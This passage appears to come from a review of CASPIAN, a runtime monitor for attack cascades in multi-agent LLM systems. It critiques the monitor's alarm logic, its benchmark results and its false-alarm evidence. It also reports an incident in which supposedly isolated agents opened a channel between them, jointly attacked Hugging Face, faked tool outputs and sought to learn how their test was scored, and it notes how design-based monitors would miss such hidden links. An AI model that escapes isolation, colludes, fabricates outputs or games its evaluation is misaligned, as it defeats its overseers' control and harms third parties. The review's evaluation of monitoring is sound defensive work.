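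Once on watch, CASPIAN raises an alarm immediately if two further checks succeed. The first requires either a phase shift, which is an abrupt change in the coupling ratio, or influence spread over several channels. An even split between two of the four channels is just enough to count as spread. The second requires a path through the team whose weakest link is at least as strong as a weighted average of all the links. If either check fails, CASPIAN waits for a number of turns equal to 1 divided by the gap, rounded up, which is two turns here. It then raises an alarm if it was on watch for at least half of those turns and detected a phase shift or a spread across channels.

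However, the further checks can't stop an alarm under the published formulas. A phase shift occurs when the relative change in the coupling ratio exceeds the fall in the gap. In the example, the relative change is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 and the gap fell by 0.3. The ratio is never above 1, so dividing by it can't make the change smaller, and this check succeeds whenever the ratio rises. The path check always succeeds because a single link counts as a path and the strongest link is never weaker than the average. The first condition for going on watch is also redundant, since λ₁ and the ratio can't both rise without raising the total. The alarm therefore sounds the first time λ₁ and the coupling ratio rise in the same turn.

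That would happen often by chance. If the two scores in the example were independent random numbers, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 each turn, λ₁ and the ratio would both rise in a quarter of turns, and about 96% of ten-turn runs would raise an alarm. Real scores are smoothed and should be less erratic. The program that Venkatesh and colleagues tested also presumably differs from their formulas. They report, for example, that raising the threshold for spread across channels from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the share of attacks detected within five turns from 75.2% to 71.0%, although the threshold would make no difference under the published rule.

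### Detection in staged attacks

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained an attack and 169 were harmless. The attacks included hidden instructions, corrupted tools and colluding agents. They ran every scenario in four frameworks for building agent teams, for a total of 2,908 runs, mostly with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. Across all runs, CASPIAN had an AUROC of 0.906, caught 79.0% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and detected 74.3% within five turns of the attack.

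The table compares it with other defences on AutoGen, the framework where it did best.

| Method | Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Detected within five turns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, which screens messages | 28.4% | 19.8% | 0.618 |
| Language-model judge, ten turns at a time | 61.2% | 44.1% | 0.763 |
| Language-model judge, whole run | 71.3% | not applicable | 0.811 |
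| BlindGuard, which looks for anomalies in the graph of messages | 64.5% | 52.1% | 0.815 |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% | 0.942 |

The paper reports two different AUROCs for CASPIAN on LLM Debate, a framework in which agents argue with one another. The AUROC is 0.915 in one comparison and 0.875 in another. The lower figure is consistent with the breakdown by attack type, where no result exceeds 0.894, and is still well above BlindGuard's 0.802.

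Part of CASPIAN's advantage comes from using more of the log. When it used messages alone, its AUROC across all frameworks fell to 0.806, close to BlindGuard's. Adding memory and tools raised it to 0.883, and execution data accounted for the rest. The form of the influence score also mattered. Replacing it with mutual information that ignored the target's history lowered the AUROC to 0.797, and replacing it with plain similarity between source and target lowered it to 0.748. Full conditional transfer entropy reached 0.908 but detected only 69.6% of attacks within five turns.

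CASPIAN is fast enough to run alongside the agents. It added 84 to 287 milliseconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds, an overhead of less than 1%, and made no extra calls to a language model. It needs no examples of attacks for training. Its accuracy depends on which model runs the agents, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the AUROC fell to 0.861 on AutoGen and 0.788 on LLM Debate.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. To calculate the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate, Venkatesh and colleagues gave each run one score, the strongest sign of a cascade at any point in it, and chose the threshold afterwards. A live monitor can't do this because it only has data from the turns so far. The share of attacks detected within five turns does come from the live alarm, but they don't report how often that alarm went off in harmless runs, and an alarm that always sounded would also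 detect every attack within five turns.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high where attacks are rare, as it was for the rare links on the microprocessor. If 1% of runs contain an attack and the monitor catches 79% of them, only about one alarm in seven would be real. This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks because attacks there outnumber harmless scenarios by more than three to one.

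### Predicting a failure and blaming an agent

Venkatesh and colleagues use "causal influence" to mean "directed, history-conditioned predictive dependence", and they state that CASPIAN makes no interventions. Predictive dependence is enough for an alarm, because if a high score reliably comes before a failure, an operator can pause the whole team of agents and look for the problem, regardless of what produced the score.

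The main results measure how well the score separates attacked runs from harmless ones. Some attacks don't succeed, so these results don't quite show that the score predicts failure. A comparison of successful and unsuccessful attacks comes closer to showing this. The two groups of runs looked almost the same before the attack. Afterwards, the gap stayed low for many turns when the attack succeeded, but recovered within a few turns when it didn't. These are averages over many runs, so they don't show how reliably an operator could tell whether an attack had succeeded in a single run.

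Isolating one agent is justified only if that agent is part of the cause. After an alarm, CASPIAN identifies the origin as the agent that had the most outgoing influence when the watch began. Venkatesh and colleagues checked this against the agent that had received the malicious instruction, corrupted memory or tampered tool output. They identified that agent from the benchmarks and execution logs, not from the influence matrix. In successful attacks, CASPIAN identified the right agent 86.0% of the time on TAMAS with AutoGen, its best result, and 72.8% on ACIArena with LLM Debate, its worst.

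This is good evidence, because the benchmarks insert the attacks from outside and the true origins are known. But CASPIAN is not compared with a simple rule, such as naming the agent that sends the most messages. That rule might also do well if the benchmarks usually attack an agent in a central position. The results also cover only real attacks, and a false alarm has no origin to find. If one alarm in seven is real and CASPIAN names the right agent for 86% of the real ones, fewer than one in eight of the agents it names would be the origin of an attack.

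CASPIAN also identifies an amplifier, which passes on more influence than it receives, and a bridge, which both receives and passes on a lot. The labels for these roles came from logs showing which agents passed on or reused corrupted material. CASPIAN identified the amplifier correctly in 69% to 81% of cases and the bridge in 65% to 73%, but it got all three roles right in only 33% to 51%. Nobody removed an identified amplifier or bridge to see whether the cascade would stop. In the web page example, removing the research agent after it had written to the shared notes would leave the instruction there for the coding agent to find.

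An operator who has paused the team could test the suspicion directly by restarting the team from a state saved just before the alarm, replacing the suspected agent's messages with neutral text, as Batra and colleagues did in debates, and checking whether the failure still happens. Because the agents' outputs vary, the operator would need to run the test several times both with and without the replacement.

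### Evidence from live agent populations

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, is the largest public record of agents interacting outside an experiment. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) measured how agents' posts changed after they commented on others' posts, and compared the change with a random baseline. They found no measurable influence, attributed the remaining similarity to shared timing, and concluded that agents ignore community feedback. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents on the same forum for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards such as upvotes. Both studies only observed the agents, so neither can settle the disagreement by showing what an agent would have written without the comment or the upvote.

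The forum also has common causes that are hard to remove. *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that all the agents fetch the same instruction file every 30 minutes. It uses six changes to this file as natural experiments, comparing behaviour before and after each. Every agent receives the changes, so there is no unaffected group to subtract, unlike in the memorisation studies. People are another common cause, since one person's prompts could make several agents post about the same thing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to infer human involvement from the timing of posts, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public records alone can't separate human prompting from the agents' own behaviour. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) shuffles its data to test whether the results depend on the network's structure, but acknowledges that this doesn't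 replace an intervention.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research used different evidence to investigate an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs which agents influenced which, mainly by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning. They followed chains of delegated work and found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that led back to one coordinator.

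Receiving an assignment shows only that an agent was exposed to it. The evidence of influence is stronger when a message contains something specific that the reader then uses. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face with a malicious upload, and after a working version appeared on the message board, hundreds of agents turned to the same method. Some might have discovered it independently, since they ran on the same models, but most probably didn't, because so many switched so soon afterwards. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to infer their motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the agents' test was scored. But such reasoning can come after the decision it explains, as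 the debate experiments showed.

METR could not query the main model involved, so it could not rerun that model's decisions with particular messages removed. AI agents did most of the reading and sometimes made mistakes, and at least 96 transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had faked. The published account describes no statistical test of influence.

A monitor like CASPIAN might have missed this incident. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, so a graph of possible links based on the system's design would have had none between them, and the monitor would have discarded their messages. Including every possible link among the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board would have required scoring about 1.4 million ordered pairs in up to four channels.

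No published study appears to have validated a statistical test of influence between agents on a live deployment. An operator could first run the monitor silently during several weeks of ordinary work and count its alarms, then send harmless marked instructions to randomly chosen agents and check whether the monitor flags the right ones.
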